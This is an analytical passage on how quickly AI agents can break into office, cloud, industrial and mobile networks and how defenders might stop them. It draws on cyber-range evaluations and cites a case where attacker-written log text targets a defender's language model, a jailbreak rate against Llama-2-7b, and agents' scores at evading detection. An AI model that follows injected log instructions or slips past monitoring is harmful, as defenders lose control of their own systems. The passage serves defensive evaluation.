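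The extra 48 requests would take an agent about 24 minutes if it sent one in each 30-second turn, and much less if it used a script. In a real network, other agents could attack other systems in the meantime. The agents in *Honeyval* had only the decoy to attack, so the experiment probably overstates how much a decoy would delay a larger operation.

Decoys are more useful for raising alerts than for delaying agents. A decoy can raise an alert at the agent's first request, so it helps the defender even if the agent recognises it at the twentieth. *Honeyval* measured how long decoys kept agents busy and how often agents recognised them. It did not measure whether an agent crossing a real network would encounter a decoy, or what a response team would do with the alert.

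### When the team is slower than the attack

One argument against relying on detection is that some attacks finish within minutes. In one of Microsoft's ARTEX cases, an agent went from searching public code for a leaked credential to taking data from a cloud key store in five minutes. The group behind the 151,000 login attempts gained privileged access in less than three hours. A team that responds within an hour has a reasonable chance of stopping the second attack but almost no chance of stopping the first.

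Longer attacks give defenders more time to respond. The Cairn operations that Unit 42 traced lasted between 20 minutes and more than 50 hours, and the median Zero Energy runs took most of a day or longer. Detection and response are therefore more likely to stop an agent that has to cross a whole network than one that needs only a single key. But an agent may not need a long attack to reach what a company most wants to protect.

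Agents can also trigger more alerts than people can handle. Suppose a security operations centre can investigate six alerts an hour and normally receives four. If an attack adds 120 alerts, the team can clear the backlog at only two an hour and needs 60 hours to catch up. An alert about another intruder could wait behind all 120. The NCSC warns of organisations being overwhelmed by the "volume, intensity and duration" of these attacks. An attacker can overload many organisations at once. CrowdStrike reported that one group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in under a fortnight and went on to work inside nine of them.

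Software can reduce the workload by combining related alerts. If it presents the 120 alerts as one incident, the team may need 20 minutes instead of 60 hours. Whether a burst overwhelms a SOC or exposes the attacker therefore depends partly on how well the SOC groups its alerts. Agents also sometimes claim exploits that don't work, and defenders still have to check them.

Defenders can automate their response too, but Dave Chismon of the NCSC, in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, calls it an "inconvenient truth" that they can't use automation as freely as attackers. He thinks the obstacle is more organisational than technical. An attacker loses little by breaking something in the victim's network, but a defender who does so harms the organisation they are trying to protect. In Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout warns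 that the wrong defensive action in hospitals or on industrial equipment can disrupt as much as the attack.

A rough calculation shows which actions a company could safely automate. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is real, *L* the loss that acting would prevent, and *H* the harm of acting on a false alarm. Acting at once is better than doing nothing if pL is greater than (1 − p)H, which means that

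p > H / (H + L)

Suppose a successful intrusion would cost $100,000. Isolating one employee's laptop by mistake costs perhaps $200 in lost work, so it is worth doing if the alert has more than a 0.2% chance of being real. Shutting down the company's ordering system by mistake might cost $300,000, so that is worth doing only if the chance is above 75%. A company could let software isolate the laptop within seconds and have a person decide whether to shut down the ordering system. The numbers are invented, but this is close to the NCSC's approach of estimating the risk of each defensive action and automating the least risky ones first.

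An attacker may be able to manipulate a language model that helps make these decisions. Microsoft warns that logs can contain text the attacker wrote, including instructions for the defender's model. It recommends using fixed rules to determine which actions the software may take, and having people approve the consequential ones.

Automation of this kind may be the only response that could stop a five-minute attack in time, but some companies won't be able to use it on their most important systems. Roth's alternative, like Haigh's, is to give attackers less to reach. This helps even where detection is poor, though it can't protect the services a company has to keep.

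### A test with a staffed SOC

Researchers could test whether detection and response stop agents by running the same agent many times against the same network and changing only the defence. In the first group of runs, software would record alerts but nobody would act on them. In the second, software would carry out low-risk actions automatically. In the third, an experienced SOC would respond as it normally does. In the fourth, the SOC would have both the automation and the authority to act without waiting for approval.

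The security operations center (SOC) team should not know when the attacks will come, because people watch more closely when they expect an intruder. The network would also need simulated employees who log in, make mistakes and set off false alarms. Otherwise, a SOC could score perfectly by treating every event as an attack.

For each run, the researchers should record when the first event was logged, when an alert appeared, when someone decided to act, and when the agent lost all access. The bottleneck would be response if alerts usually came early and the agent still finished, or detection if the agent often finished without any alert. Repeating the runs with agents told to avoid attention would show how much the defence relies on agents being noisy, and the researchers could report those results without publishing the methods.

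About 23 runs in each group would usually be enough to distinguish an 80% success rate from a 40% one. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost in Zero Energy, the model would cost about $3,900 per group. The SOC would cost much more, because its staff would have to cover about 350 hours of attacks per group, plus the quiet periods between them. This may be one reason evaluators have tested agents against software more often than against people.

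## Office and cloud networks

Most cyber ranges imitate office networks, so we know more about what agents can do there than anywhere else. AISI has published detailed results for two such ranges. In April 2026 the best model finished the easier one in 3 of 10 attempts, and by December two models were finishing the harder one every time. Cloud networks have had far less testing, although most organisations now depend on them. Much of what we know about them comes from one exercise that AISI ran on its own systems.

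### The Last Ones

The Last Ones imitates a small, weakly defended company network. AISI arranged its weaknesses into a chain of 32 steps, which it estimates would take a human about 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to break in. The designers also planted the route, so every step is possible and an agent that searches thoroughly enough should find what it needs.

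| Model | When AISI reported the result | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | No complete runs; 16 steps on average |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 runs complete; 22 steps on average |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 runs complete |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 runs complete |
| GLM-5.2, an open-weight model | July 2026 | About as far as Claude Opus 4.5 |
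| GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 | July 2026 | Nearly the whole chain |

The May scores are in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), and the July results are in The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Mythos Preview has two scores because AISI received a newer version of the model between its April and May reports.

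Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* notes that GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish the range. A difference of one completed run means little, because a score of 3 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. These runs therefore can't establish that the later Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5. The older models' results are even less certain, because AISI gave Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 only five runs each at the full budget of 100 million tokens.

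The average number of steps shows roughly where the runs failed. If the first version of Mythos Preview finished three runs and averaged 22 steps over all ten, its seven unfinished runs averaged about 18 steps. If the risk of failure were the same at every step, those seven would have stopped after about 12 steps on average. The difference is probably because the later part of the range was harder or because the model ran out of tokens there, but ten runs are too few to tell which.

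According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, AISI thought in April that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once it had network access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, and planned to build ranges with endpoint protection and real-time incident response. Zero Energy has endpoint protection but no real-time incident response.

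### A range with no planted route

The Zero Energy network represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with SpecterOps, an American security company. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the technical report by AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, the aim was to test whether models can find and exploit a path through a network whose designers had considered possible attacks. Diario TI reports that the NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete route to the goal.

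The network uses Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing the accounts and permissions of Windows computers. It has three separate Active Directory "forests", one each for the company's ordinary business, its administrators and its researchers. A forest is a security boundary, so control of one shouldn't automatically give an intruder control of another. Help Net Security lists further protections:

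- employees use single sign-on, so one central system handles their logins;
- administrators have a dedicated workstation for sensitive work, which keeps their credentials off ordinary machines;
- the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, which makes it harder to alter messages or read them;
- endpoint protection runs automatically.

The agent started on a machine with network access but no account in the company. Its goal was to get the password hash of the built-in administrator in the research part of the network. A hash is a scrambled form of a password that a computer stores instead of the password. This one would give the agent control of the research department's Windows systems. AISI gave the models no hints about how to reach this goal.

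| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No solved run | No solved run |

An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra, according to Mathur. GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73.1 million tokens, the figure we used earlier to estimate how fast it processed text. A perfect score over 12 runs leaves some doubt about reliability, since a model that succeeds 78% of the time would still succeed in all 12 about one time in twenty.

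In July, Sol got through nearly all of The Last Ones, so it could already follow a long chain of weaknesses that someone had planted. In Zero Energy, where the Astra models succeeded, it had to find a route that nobody had planned, and it never did. In Irregular's separate tests of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, Sol succeeded 85% of the time and GPT-6 Astra every time, a wider gap than on network attacks. Both comparisons suggest that Astra's main advantage was in finding flaws, although Zero Energy was also harder in other ways.

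Even when a cyber range has no planted route, a model that recognises it as a test can reasonably assume that the goal is reachable and keep going. In a real network, an agent might spend 15 hours on a goal it can't reach, and the attacker would have to decide when to stop paying for the attempt.

### Fifteen hours or five?

*OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, an AFP story in The Straits Times, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took "just over five hours". That was its fastest run, at 5 hours 18 minutes. Engadget gives both this time and the median of 15.4 hours, which is the better guide to a typical attempt.

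However, the fastest time matters more if an attacker runs several copies against the same company and needs only one of them to succeed. If each copy independently has an even chance of finishing within the median time, the chance that at least one of *n* copies does so is

P = 1 − 0.5ⁿ

At least one of two copies would finish within 15.4 hours 75% of the time, and at least one of four would do so 94% of the time. If twelve copies ran until the first reached the goal after 5.3 hours, they would use about 64 hours of agent time in total. The median run cost about $11 an hour and the fastest about $9, so the attempt would cost roughly $600–700.

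This calculation assumes that the copies don't interfere with one another. In AISI's tests each run was a separate attempt, but copies in one real network could lock an account or crash a service that another copy was using. They would also create more activity for defenders to detect. A company should therefore plan for an attack that takes a few hours, but should not treat five hours as the normal time.

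AISI's 12 attempts took at least 124 hours in total, but Diario TI dates the tests to 10–13 November, which is 96 hours at most, so some attempts must have run at the same time. An organisation with enough access to a model can therefore run several long attacks in a week, even when each takes most of a day.

### What the test conditions removed

The router fault is the most important qualification to the Zero Energy result. AISI intended the models to break into machines on the outer network before they could reach the protected services behind them. The fault let the models skip that stage and reach even the domain controllers, the servers that check logins and store the company's user accounts.

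The fault removed much of the limit on what the models could reach. It probably also saved them some of the tool work that older agents had failed at. It didn't give them a login, so they still had to get past the protections on the internal services. Sol probably had the same advantage, because AISI tested it on the same range. If so, the fault alone wasn't enough to solve the range.

The result still matters despite the fault, because real companies also have networks that differ from their plans, and an attacker would find and use the difference as the models did. The NCSC had reviewed the design, but AISI set up one router incorrectly and its own checks missed the error. We can't tell how often the models would have succeeded against the network AISI meant to build. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation in the next version and test one starting position outside the network and one inside,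 which should answer this.

A response team is the limit that could most plausibly have stopped the models, but there was none. Nobody was there to notice an odd login on the first evening and block the account, so the models ran for a median of 15.4 hours with no risk that a person would remove them.

Irregular's results suggest that the models may be weaker at avoiding detection than at other skills. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on the evasion tasks and Sol scored 51%, although Astra was clearly better at finding flaws. If those tasks resemble what an intruder has to do in a monitored office, the models improved least at avoiding detection, which Zero Energy left out. The tasks were separate exercises rather than attempts to hide from a working SOC, so this is only a hint, but it is a reason not to assume that a model that breaks into networks more easily is also harder to catch.

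AISI also had to switch off some Windows defences because they didn't work well in a simulated network. One was Credential Guard, which isolates stored login secrets so that malicious software can't easily copy them. Turning it off removed one obstacle to changing identity, another step where older agents often got stuck. Credential Guard doesn't protect every place where Windows keeps password hashes, so turning it off would have helped the models only if they took secrets from the places it does protect.

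The machines also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, so the network was at least two months behind when the tests took place in November. It may have had a known flaw that a company patching within days would have closed. The models did a good deal of original research, so they may not have needed such a flaw. Rerunning the tests with current patches would give better evidence of whether the missing updates mattered.

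Several other conditions matter less or could work in either direction.

| Condition | Limit it removed or weakened | Likely importance |
|---|---|---|
| AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards | The provider's refusals and misuse classifiers | Large for customers of a hosted model, small for anyone with a comparable open-weight model |
| The goal was one password hash | The time and risk of copying out data or keeping access | Large for an attacker who wants a company's files, smaller for one who only wants control |
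| The network was small, with no legacy clutter | The time needed to search for a route | Uncertain, because old systems also provide more ways in |
| There were no real users | The chance that an employee notices something | Uncertain, because there was also nobody to deceive |
| The internet was off | The need to keep an outside link to captured machines | Uncertain, because the models also couldn't look anything up |

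### Agents on live office networks

In 2025, Lin, Jones and colleagues had ten security professionals, six existing agents and their own scaffold, ARTEMIS, look for vulnerabilities among about 8,000 machines in 12 parts of a working university network. Their paper, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), provides a rare comparison between agents and people outside a cyber range.

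ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It found nine valid vulnerabilities, and 82% of its submissions were valid. One version cost about $18 an hour to run, while a professional tester costs $60. The existing scaffolds did worse than most of the professionals. ARTEMIS used general-purpose models that anyone could pay to use, so much of its advantage probably came from its scaffold, which creates subagents for particular jobs and checks findings before submitting them. Incalmo's results also suggest that an agent's performance depends heavily on its scaffold.

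The university's network was large and untidy, which seems to have helped the agent. ARTEMIS could examine many machines in parallel, while a person who found something interesting had to choose between following it up and continuing to search. This weakens the older argument that real networks would confuse agents, at least for finding individual flaws.

Tools both limited and helped ARTEMIS. It struggled with tasks that required a graphical interface, but it found a flaw in an old server whose web page would not load in modern browsers. The professionals gave up on the page, while ARTEMIS loaded it with a command-line program. ARTEMIS also submitted more false findings than the professionals did.

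The study doesn't show whether an uninvited agent would have been caught, because the university had agreed to the test. The scoring also rewarded many separate findings, which is work that's easy to divide among agents. Reaching a particular administrator's account takes a series of steps that depend on one another, and an agent that is good at collecting findings could be bad at this. The Astra models did well at this second kind of task in Zero Energy, so by late 2026 there was at least one strong result for each kind, though on different networks and with different models.

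Attacks by criminals and spies are evidence of how agents perform in unfriendly conditions, but we rarely know what the agent did. On 27 November 2026, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions, announced disruption to some of its online services, and later confirmed that a cyberattack had caused it. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack. The government is still investigating and hasn't named the tools or the attackers. Benefit payments continued, and the department said it had no evidence so far that customers' data had been lost.

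Investigators have not yet published enough about the DWP attack for us to learn much from it about any of the limits. An agent might have carried out the whole intrusion, or a person might have used a model to write one script. It would help to know how the attackers got in, how long they stayed, and what first alerted the department.

The national figures are more informative. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro, but some of this increase may reflect better recognition. The NCSC published guidance on attacking agents that month, and an organisation that had just read it might label an incident "AI-assisted" that it would have reported as an ordinary intrusion in the spring.

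IBTimes UK reports that the NCSC thinks these tools made attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper. The agency doesn't think they gave attackers abilities that ordinary attackers lacked. Attackers on live networks may not yet have needed original research like that in Zero Energy, because many companies still leave easier openings.

The British government's planned Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require providers of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. If those reports also recorded when an intrusion began and when someone noticed it, they would provide the values of *T* and *D* that are mostly missing now for agents in real networks.

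### A five-step path through AISI's cloud

An intruder can move through a cloud without reaching a new machine. A cloud account is a set of identities with permissions, and people or software using one identity can often ask the provider for the temporary rights of another. The provider grants them within moments if the permissions allow it. One mistaken permission can therefore connect parts of a cloud that its owners think are separate.

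AISI looked for mistakes like this in the platform its researchers use, which runs on Amazon Web Services. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* (AISI, July 2026) describes a two-week exercise on a separate staging copy of the platform with no real data. The imagined attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access to one virtual machine and wanted to gain further rights, steal credentials or read other researchers' data.

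The team tried three ways of using the models. In the one that was easiest to set up, a coding agent read the platform's private source code and reported problems. This produced the most findings rated "high" or "critical", but an experienced engineer found that many were less serious than the model had rated them or couldn't be exploited at all. Some were deliberate design choices, and others were already handled by code the model hadn't checked. Because an expert had to sort through the findings, this method took the most human work of the three.

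In the other two methods, the models could act on the running system. One used an autonomous agent. In the other, a security researcher steered the model and approved each action before it ran. Both found the five-step path to other users' work and data, which required no action from the victim. One model found the attack using less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000.

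An agent that can test its ideas, rather than only read, can filter out false findings without an engineer's help. This matters to an attacker who has no engineer familiar with the platform. If the agent suspects that a permission is too generous, it can try to use it and see what happens. But every test is also an action in someone else's system, and a refused request can leave a record.

Those records helped one of AISI's two detection systems. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced one, which scanned the cloud environment and had a small sensor on each host, flagged some of it, including unexpected network traffic and repeated attempts to take on other credentials. The staging version had the same detection systems as the real platform, so the exercise is fairly good evidence of how they would have performed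 there.

An agent's uncertainty about its permissions helps defenders, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an agent makes 40 refused requests while looking for a path, and each has a 5% chance of raising an alert. The chance of at least one alert would be 87%. If the agent already knew which five steps to take, and each carried the same risk, the chance would be 23%. Information about a network therefore makes an attack both shorter and less likely to raise an alert.

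In many clouds, the programmers' files contain this information. AISI's engineers define their platform in Python code, so anyone who can read that code can learn most of the platform's layout. In Unit 42's ransomware case, the victim's code repositories also contained credentials. A company should probably guard the code that defines its cloud almost as carefully as the cloud itself.

AISI's exercise showed that one system could notice an agent, but not whether an alert would have come before the agent reached the data, or whether someone would have acted on it. AISI reported the flaws that the models found, but not each model's success rate, so we can't compare the cloud result directly with the 12 successes out of 12 in Zero Energy, even though the two attacks cost similar amounts.

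Still, AISI hadn't planted a route in either test, and in both the models exploited a configuration error that careful people had missed. Finding such errors means checking many settings and working out how they combine, which models can do cheaply and for a long time. Defenders can also use models to find these errors, as AISI did here, and fix them before an attacker arrives.

### Where the two kinds of network differ

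Unlike the company in Zero Energy, most organisations use both office machines and cloud services. They often have a cloud identity provider, which checks logins for many systems. An intruder can therefore start in either the office network or the cloud and finish in the other, as happened in Unit 42's ransomware case.

A shared identity provider also lets a defender shut an intruder out of dozens of services by blocking one account, which is much faster than blocking access to each service separately. But the block may not end a session that the intruder has already opened. If sessions last an hour and nobody cancels them, the intruder may keep access for up to an hour after the company thinks it has removed the account. An hour is more than enough time for the five-minute theft from a cloud key store described earlier.

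Attacks that short make response time a more serious problem in the cloud than the Zero Energy times suggest. The agent in that case needed only a valid credential and the right permission. If the credential had given no access to the key store, the attack would have failed however slowly the company responded. Narrow permissions can therefore provide much of the protection in a cloud that segmentation provides in an office.

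Tools are probably less of an obstacle in the cloud too. Thousands of companies use the same provider and control their systems through the same documented interface, so an agent that can list one company's storage can list another's with few changes. Office networks have a more varied mix of machines, protocols and old software, which gives an agent more chances to use the wrong command. Nobody seems to have tested the same model on matched office and cloud networks, so this is an inference from how the systems work.

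Logs may be more useful to defenders in a cloud than on an office network, because the cloud provider can record administrative actions in one place, and an intruder who controls a single machine usually can't erase that record. On an office network, the evidence may be spread over hundreds of machines, and an intruder may be able to alter it on the machines it controls.

| Limit | On-premises network | Cloud network |
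|---|---|---|
| Delay | Measured: GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to solve Zero Energy. Inferred: most waits for the network itself are short. | Measured: in one real attack, five minutes from leaked credential to stolen data. Inferred: longer attacks depend mainly on how long the agent searches for a usable permission. |
| Reachability | Measured: a router fault let the Astra models reach protected services directly. Inferred: segmentation would otherwise have slowed them. | Measured: five chained steps took an ordinary user's access to other users' data on AISI's platform. Inferred: permissions matter more than location. |
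| Quotas | Inferred: account lockouts limit password guessing, but few other actions have a quota. | Inferred: the provider also limits how fast a customer can send administrative requests and how many machines it can start. |
| Tools | Measured: the Astra models built or repaired what they needed, while older agents often failed on intermediate machines. | Measured: models found and exploited flaws on AISI's platform. Inferred: a uniform interface causes fewer tool errors. |
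| Logging | Inferred: evidence is spread across machines, and an intruder may be able to alter some of it. Zero Energy had no team to read it. | Measured: one of AISI's detection systems flagged nothing, and the other flagged some of the agent's behaviour. Inferred: central logs are harder to erase. |

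## Industrial, wireless and mobile networks

In an office or a cloud service, an agent can usually pause between steps because the machines stay in place and respond quickly. In other settings, timing may limit the agent more. A factory controller acts many times a second, a passing car leaves radio range within seconds, and a message sent through seawater can take longer to arrive than a model takes to reply. The best evidence on these other settings comes from a cyber range in which AISI simulated an industrial control system.

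### Cooling Tower

Help Net Security describes the Cooling Tower range as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The attack passes through ordinary IT systems before it reaches the controls. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete the range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model got stuck in the IT sections, so its failure doesn't necessarily mean it is bad at attacking operational technology (OT).

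OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stalled in the same part of the range, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Digital Watch notes that no model had completed the range by then, although AISI had tested seven earlier models on its two ranges.

In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, making it the first model to do so. As in The Last Ones, the agent already had access to the network and nobody was defending it.

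Cooling Tower has only 7 steps, compared with 32 in The Last Ones, but each one seems to be harder or to involve more work. If the steps were equally difficult and independent, the model's 30% success rate on Cooling Tower would imply about 84% success per step. The same version of the model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, or about 98.4% per step under the same assumptions. The failure rate per step was therefore about ten times higher in Cooling Tower, though this is a rough estimate based on only ten attempts on each range.

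The three completions show that a model that gets past the office part can sometimes handle the controls too. AISI gives only the number of completions, so the other seven attempts could have ended in either part. AISI could test the control part separately by starting some runs inside the control network. If the model nearly always finished from there, the office part would be the main obstacle, and a company could protect its plant mainly by protecting its office. If the model still failed most of the time, the controllers would be an obstacle too.

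The IT sections of Cooling Tower would probably be less of an obstacle to the strongest models today, judging by later results on AISI's office ranges. But those results are little evidence that the models are skilled with industrial equipment.

### What changes inside a plant

A programmable logic controller (PLC) runs most industrial equipment. This small, sturdy computer repeatedly reads sensors, executes a fixed program and sets valves or motors. Each cycle often takes only a few hundredths of a second. At 20 milliseconds per cycle, a controller completes 100 cycles while a model takes two seconds to reply. An attacker can still prepare a program that keeps up with the controller, or change a setting it reads, such as a target temperature, but has to work out in advance what to do.

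An agent will find it harder to work out what the equipment does in an industrial network than in an office. Water plants may differ in their pumps, wiring and names for the same valve, even though two companies' offices may use the same version of Windows. A number in a controller's memory could be a temperature or a tank level, and the network traffic may not show which. The agent may find the answer in engineering drawings or on an operator's screen, which are often on ordinary computers, so it has another reason to spend time in the office network first.

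Specialised protocols are probably a smaller obstacle. Modbus, a protocol from 1979 that many plants still use, is simple and publicly documented. Xu and colleagues cite a study in which ChatGPT wrote Modbus messages aimed at equipment in an electricity grid. They also describe LLMPot, a honeypot in which language models imitate industrial devices. Its replies were valid 93% of the time and matched a real device's byte for byte 88% of the time, though it had trouble with functions that have no fixed length. Both studies suggest that models can learn these protocols, but neither shows an agent attacking a plant. Defenders could use LLMPot as a decoy in a plant.

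Many controllers also accept commands without checking who sent them. The ordinary form of the Modbus protocol has no password or signature, and owners can seldom stop a plant to install updates. Protection therefore depends largely on keeping intruders away from the controllers. After cyberattacks on water systems in Minnesota, the US agency CISA urged water utilities to take their PLCs off the internet and put any necessary remote access behind a gateway or virtual private network that requires users to log in. OffSec's *What the recent water systems cyber attacks reveal about critical infrastructure security* calls this an important first step and adds that operational environments need further controls. The advice is useful whether or not an attacker has an agent. If a controller is on the internet, an attacker can skip the office network, where the early models got stuck.

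Mistakes can be worse for an intruder in a plant than in an office. Some old controllers stop working when a scanner sends them too many requests, and a wrong command can make a safety system shut the process down. Agents in the older tests often worked by trial and error, which would be a poor method in a plant for anyone who wants to stay hidden. A criminal who only wants to stop production may not mind causing an emergency shutdown, since that also stops production.

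The physical process also takes time, so the attacker may have to wait after giving the last command. If *T_p* is the time the equipment takes to reach a harmful state, the earlier condition for a successful attack, T < D + R, becomes

T + T_p < D + R

If a tank has room for another 20 cubic metres and inflow exceeds outflow by 30 cubic metres an hour, the tank overflows after 40 minutes. An operator who sees the level rising can close a valve by hand, even if the security team has missed the intrusion. An attacker might falsify the readings, as Stuxnet did, but a gauge that isn't on the network would still show the true level. But equipment that spins or carries high voltage can fail in seconds, so only automatic protection can save it.

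If the defence fails, the damage can spread well beyond the plant. Khan, Volpatto and colleagues, in *Cyber Range for Industrial Control Systems (CR-ICS) for Simulating Attack Scenarios*, warn of physical damage and cascading disruptions to supplies of water, electricity or gas. This makes both slow and mistaken responses more harmful.

A plant's regular traffic should make intruders easier to notice, but Help Net Security's *A safer way to break industrial systems (on purpose)* (2025) reports that most datasets for training detection models cover a single control environment, and that a model trained on one system may fail on another. The researchers it describes propose generating data from several simulated systems. Companies should therefore test detection software on their own plants before relying on it, since good results at a water plant may not carry over to a railway.

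An attacker can also stop a plant without reaching a controller. In 2021 the American company Colonial Pipeline shut down its fuel pipeline after ransomware infected its office computers. The results from office ranges, rather than those from Cooling Tower, apply to an attack like that.

### Static, mobile and infrastructure-free networks

Xu and colleagues' survey covers many more kinds of network than AISI's ranges do. It sorts them into three classes by whether their infrastructure is fixed, mobile or absent, and argues that agents threaten each class differently.

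| Class | Networks that Xu and colleagues include | What they claim |
|---|---|---|
| Static infrastructure | Mobile operators' core networks and base stations, offices, data centres, networks that software reconfigures centrally, electricity grids, quantum networks | Agents break in once and stay for a long time |
| Mobile infrastructure | Connected devices, satellites, ad hoc networks, vehicles, drones, underwater networks | Agents succeed by replanning whenever the radio conditions or connections change |
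| Infrastructure-free | Social networks, content-delivery networks, blockchains, digital twins, virtual reality, networks of AI agents | Agents create false identities, spread false content and disrupt the trust between participants |

Distinguishing fixed networks from moving ones is useful, because an agent can return to a machine in a fixed network the next day but may never find it again in a moving one. However, Xu and colleagues classify several networks in surprising ways. They put ad hoc networks, in which devices relay messages for one another, in the mobile class, even though they say these networks have no fixed infrastructure. They call content-delivery networks infrastructure-free, even though these consist largely of servers in data centres, which store copies of websites close to their users.

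The third class seems to be defined more by what an attacker manipulates than by how the network is built. For example, one cited study found that misinformation could spread through a community of AI agents within minutes and reduce the community's task success by 42%. The attacker doesn't need to gain a foothold or cross a network, so the limits on intrusions mostly don't apply.

Differences within a class can also be larger than those between classes. Satellites and cars are both in the mobile class, but only a satellite's path can be predicted days ahead. A network's class is less useful for judging what limits an agent than how long the target stays reachable, how long each message takes, and whether the agent can prepare its actions in advance.

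### What the cited studies measured

Many of the studies behind Xu and colleagues' claims are about defence. Besides the satellite anomaly detector mentioned earlier, they discuss a system that predicts how a satellite network should behave. It cut the average time to detect an attack by 42%. All three ad hoc network works they discuss are about recognising attacks. Their underwater examples are a detector with 96.4% accuracy, a study of ChatGPT as an aid in writing security tools, and a paper on the shortage of data.

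Xu and colleagues argue that such work is "dual-use", meaning that an attacker could adapt it. This is sometimes true, since a model that can interpret a satellite's data might help someone forge it. But recognising a forged message is a different task from sending one at the right moment from the right place, so a detector's accuracy doesn't measure how often an attack would succeed.

Other studies measure only one part of an attack. AttackLLM, a system of several agents, produced attack patterns for industrial control systems that were better and more varied than those written by people. Xu and colleagues say the method avoids the need for an expensive physical test site, though they also describe it as outperforming human experts in tests on a water-treatment plant, which could suggest that the agents had attacked one. A good description of an attack is evidence of planning, but an agent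 carrying it out would also face the problems with tools and connections.

In one study of connected devices, the language model was the target. The attackers got past the safeguards of Llama-2-7b, a small open-weight model, in 76% of attempts. This result matters to anyone who puts such a model in a device, but it isn't evidence that a model can break into one.

The most misleading example is Xu and colleagues' claim that an agent using Incalmo compromised nine of ten "mobile-core testbeds" with 25–50 machines each, partly by exploiting signalling protocols, which parts of a mobile operator's network use to set up calls and track devices. This doesn't match Singer and colleagues' own account, in which the networks consist of ordinary company machines and none of Incalmo's five actions involves phone signalling. The nine-in-ten figure may come from an earlier version of the study, before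 it grew to 40 networks.

Xu and colleagues discuss eight works under mobile cores and base stations, but describe only Incalmo as an agent attacking a network of machines. The others mostly detect attacks, translate instructions into network settings or review the risks. The survey therefore provides no measurement of an agent attacking a mobile core. The error about Incalmo is also a reason to treat the survey's other figures with some caution until someone checks them against the original papers.

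### Two seconds against the speed of the network

Xu and colleagues' boldest claim is that agents on mobile networks reduce the time to impact "from hours to milliseconds". The only reply time they give is much longer. It comes from a honeypot that recorded 8.13 million interactions in three months on the public internet and identified eight as probable LLM agents, which typically answered within 1.7 seconds. At 77 tokens a second, the speed the survey lists for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model could write about 130 tokens in that time. Two seconds is therefore a reasonable figure for a short reply, while a turn that includes long reasoning and a slow tool may take 30 seconds.

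Some links are so slow that a faster model would hardly speed up an attack. Underwater devices mostly communicate by sound, because radio waves fade quickly in water, and sound travels there at about 1,500 metres a second. Over a distance of 5 kilometres, a message and its answer take 6.7 seconds. If the model takes two seconds to reply, each turn takes 8.7 seconds, so a model that answered instantly would make the attack only 1.3 times faster.

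Underwater, low capacity is a bigger problem than delay. At 10 kilobits a second, a good speed for an acoustic link, the 400-kilobyte request from the earlier example would take more than five minutes to send. An attacker would have to run the scaffold on a ship or on shore, where it can reach the model without the acoustic link, and send only short commands through the water.

The controllers in a car exchange some messages every few hundredths of a second. As in a plant, only a program the attacker prepared beforehand could respond that quickly.

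Movement also limits how long an agent can work at all. If two radios have a range of *r* metres and pass close to each other at a relative speed of *v*, and each turn takes *d* seconds, the number of turns available is

n = 2r / (v × d)

Two vehicles with a range of 300 metres and a relative speed of 30 metres a second stay in contact for 20 seconds, long enough for an agent to take ten turns of two seconds each. If both drive at 30 metres a second in opposite directions, their relative speed doubles and the agent has time for only five turns. If each turn takes 30 seconds, the vehicles lose contact before the agent finishes its first.

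This is one of the few cases in which a faster model could make an attack possible, not just shorter. An agent that takes 30 seconds per turn loses contact before it can act on what it learns, and cutting the turn to two seconds could give it time to act. But an attacker can often avoid this time limit by following the other car, which keeps it in range for the whole journey. If the car connects to its manufacturer's servers, the attacker can also reach it through them from anywhere. The contact time limits attacks on strangers who happen to drive past, which are probably the least useful to an attacker who wants a particular car.

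### Drones and vehicles

The most relevant drone experiment that Xu and colleagues cite is Net-GPT, in which a hostile drone gets between another drone and its ground control station. A language model on a nearby server analyzes the traffic and predicts what genuine messages would look like, so that the hostile drone can send forged ones. Xu and colleagues report that the model generated network packets with 95% accuracy and that the interception lasted 30 minutes without expert help.

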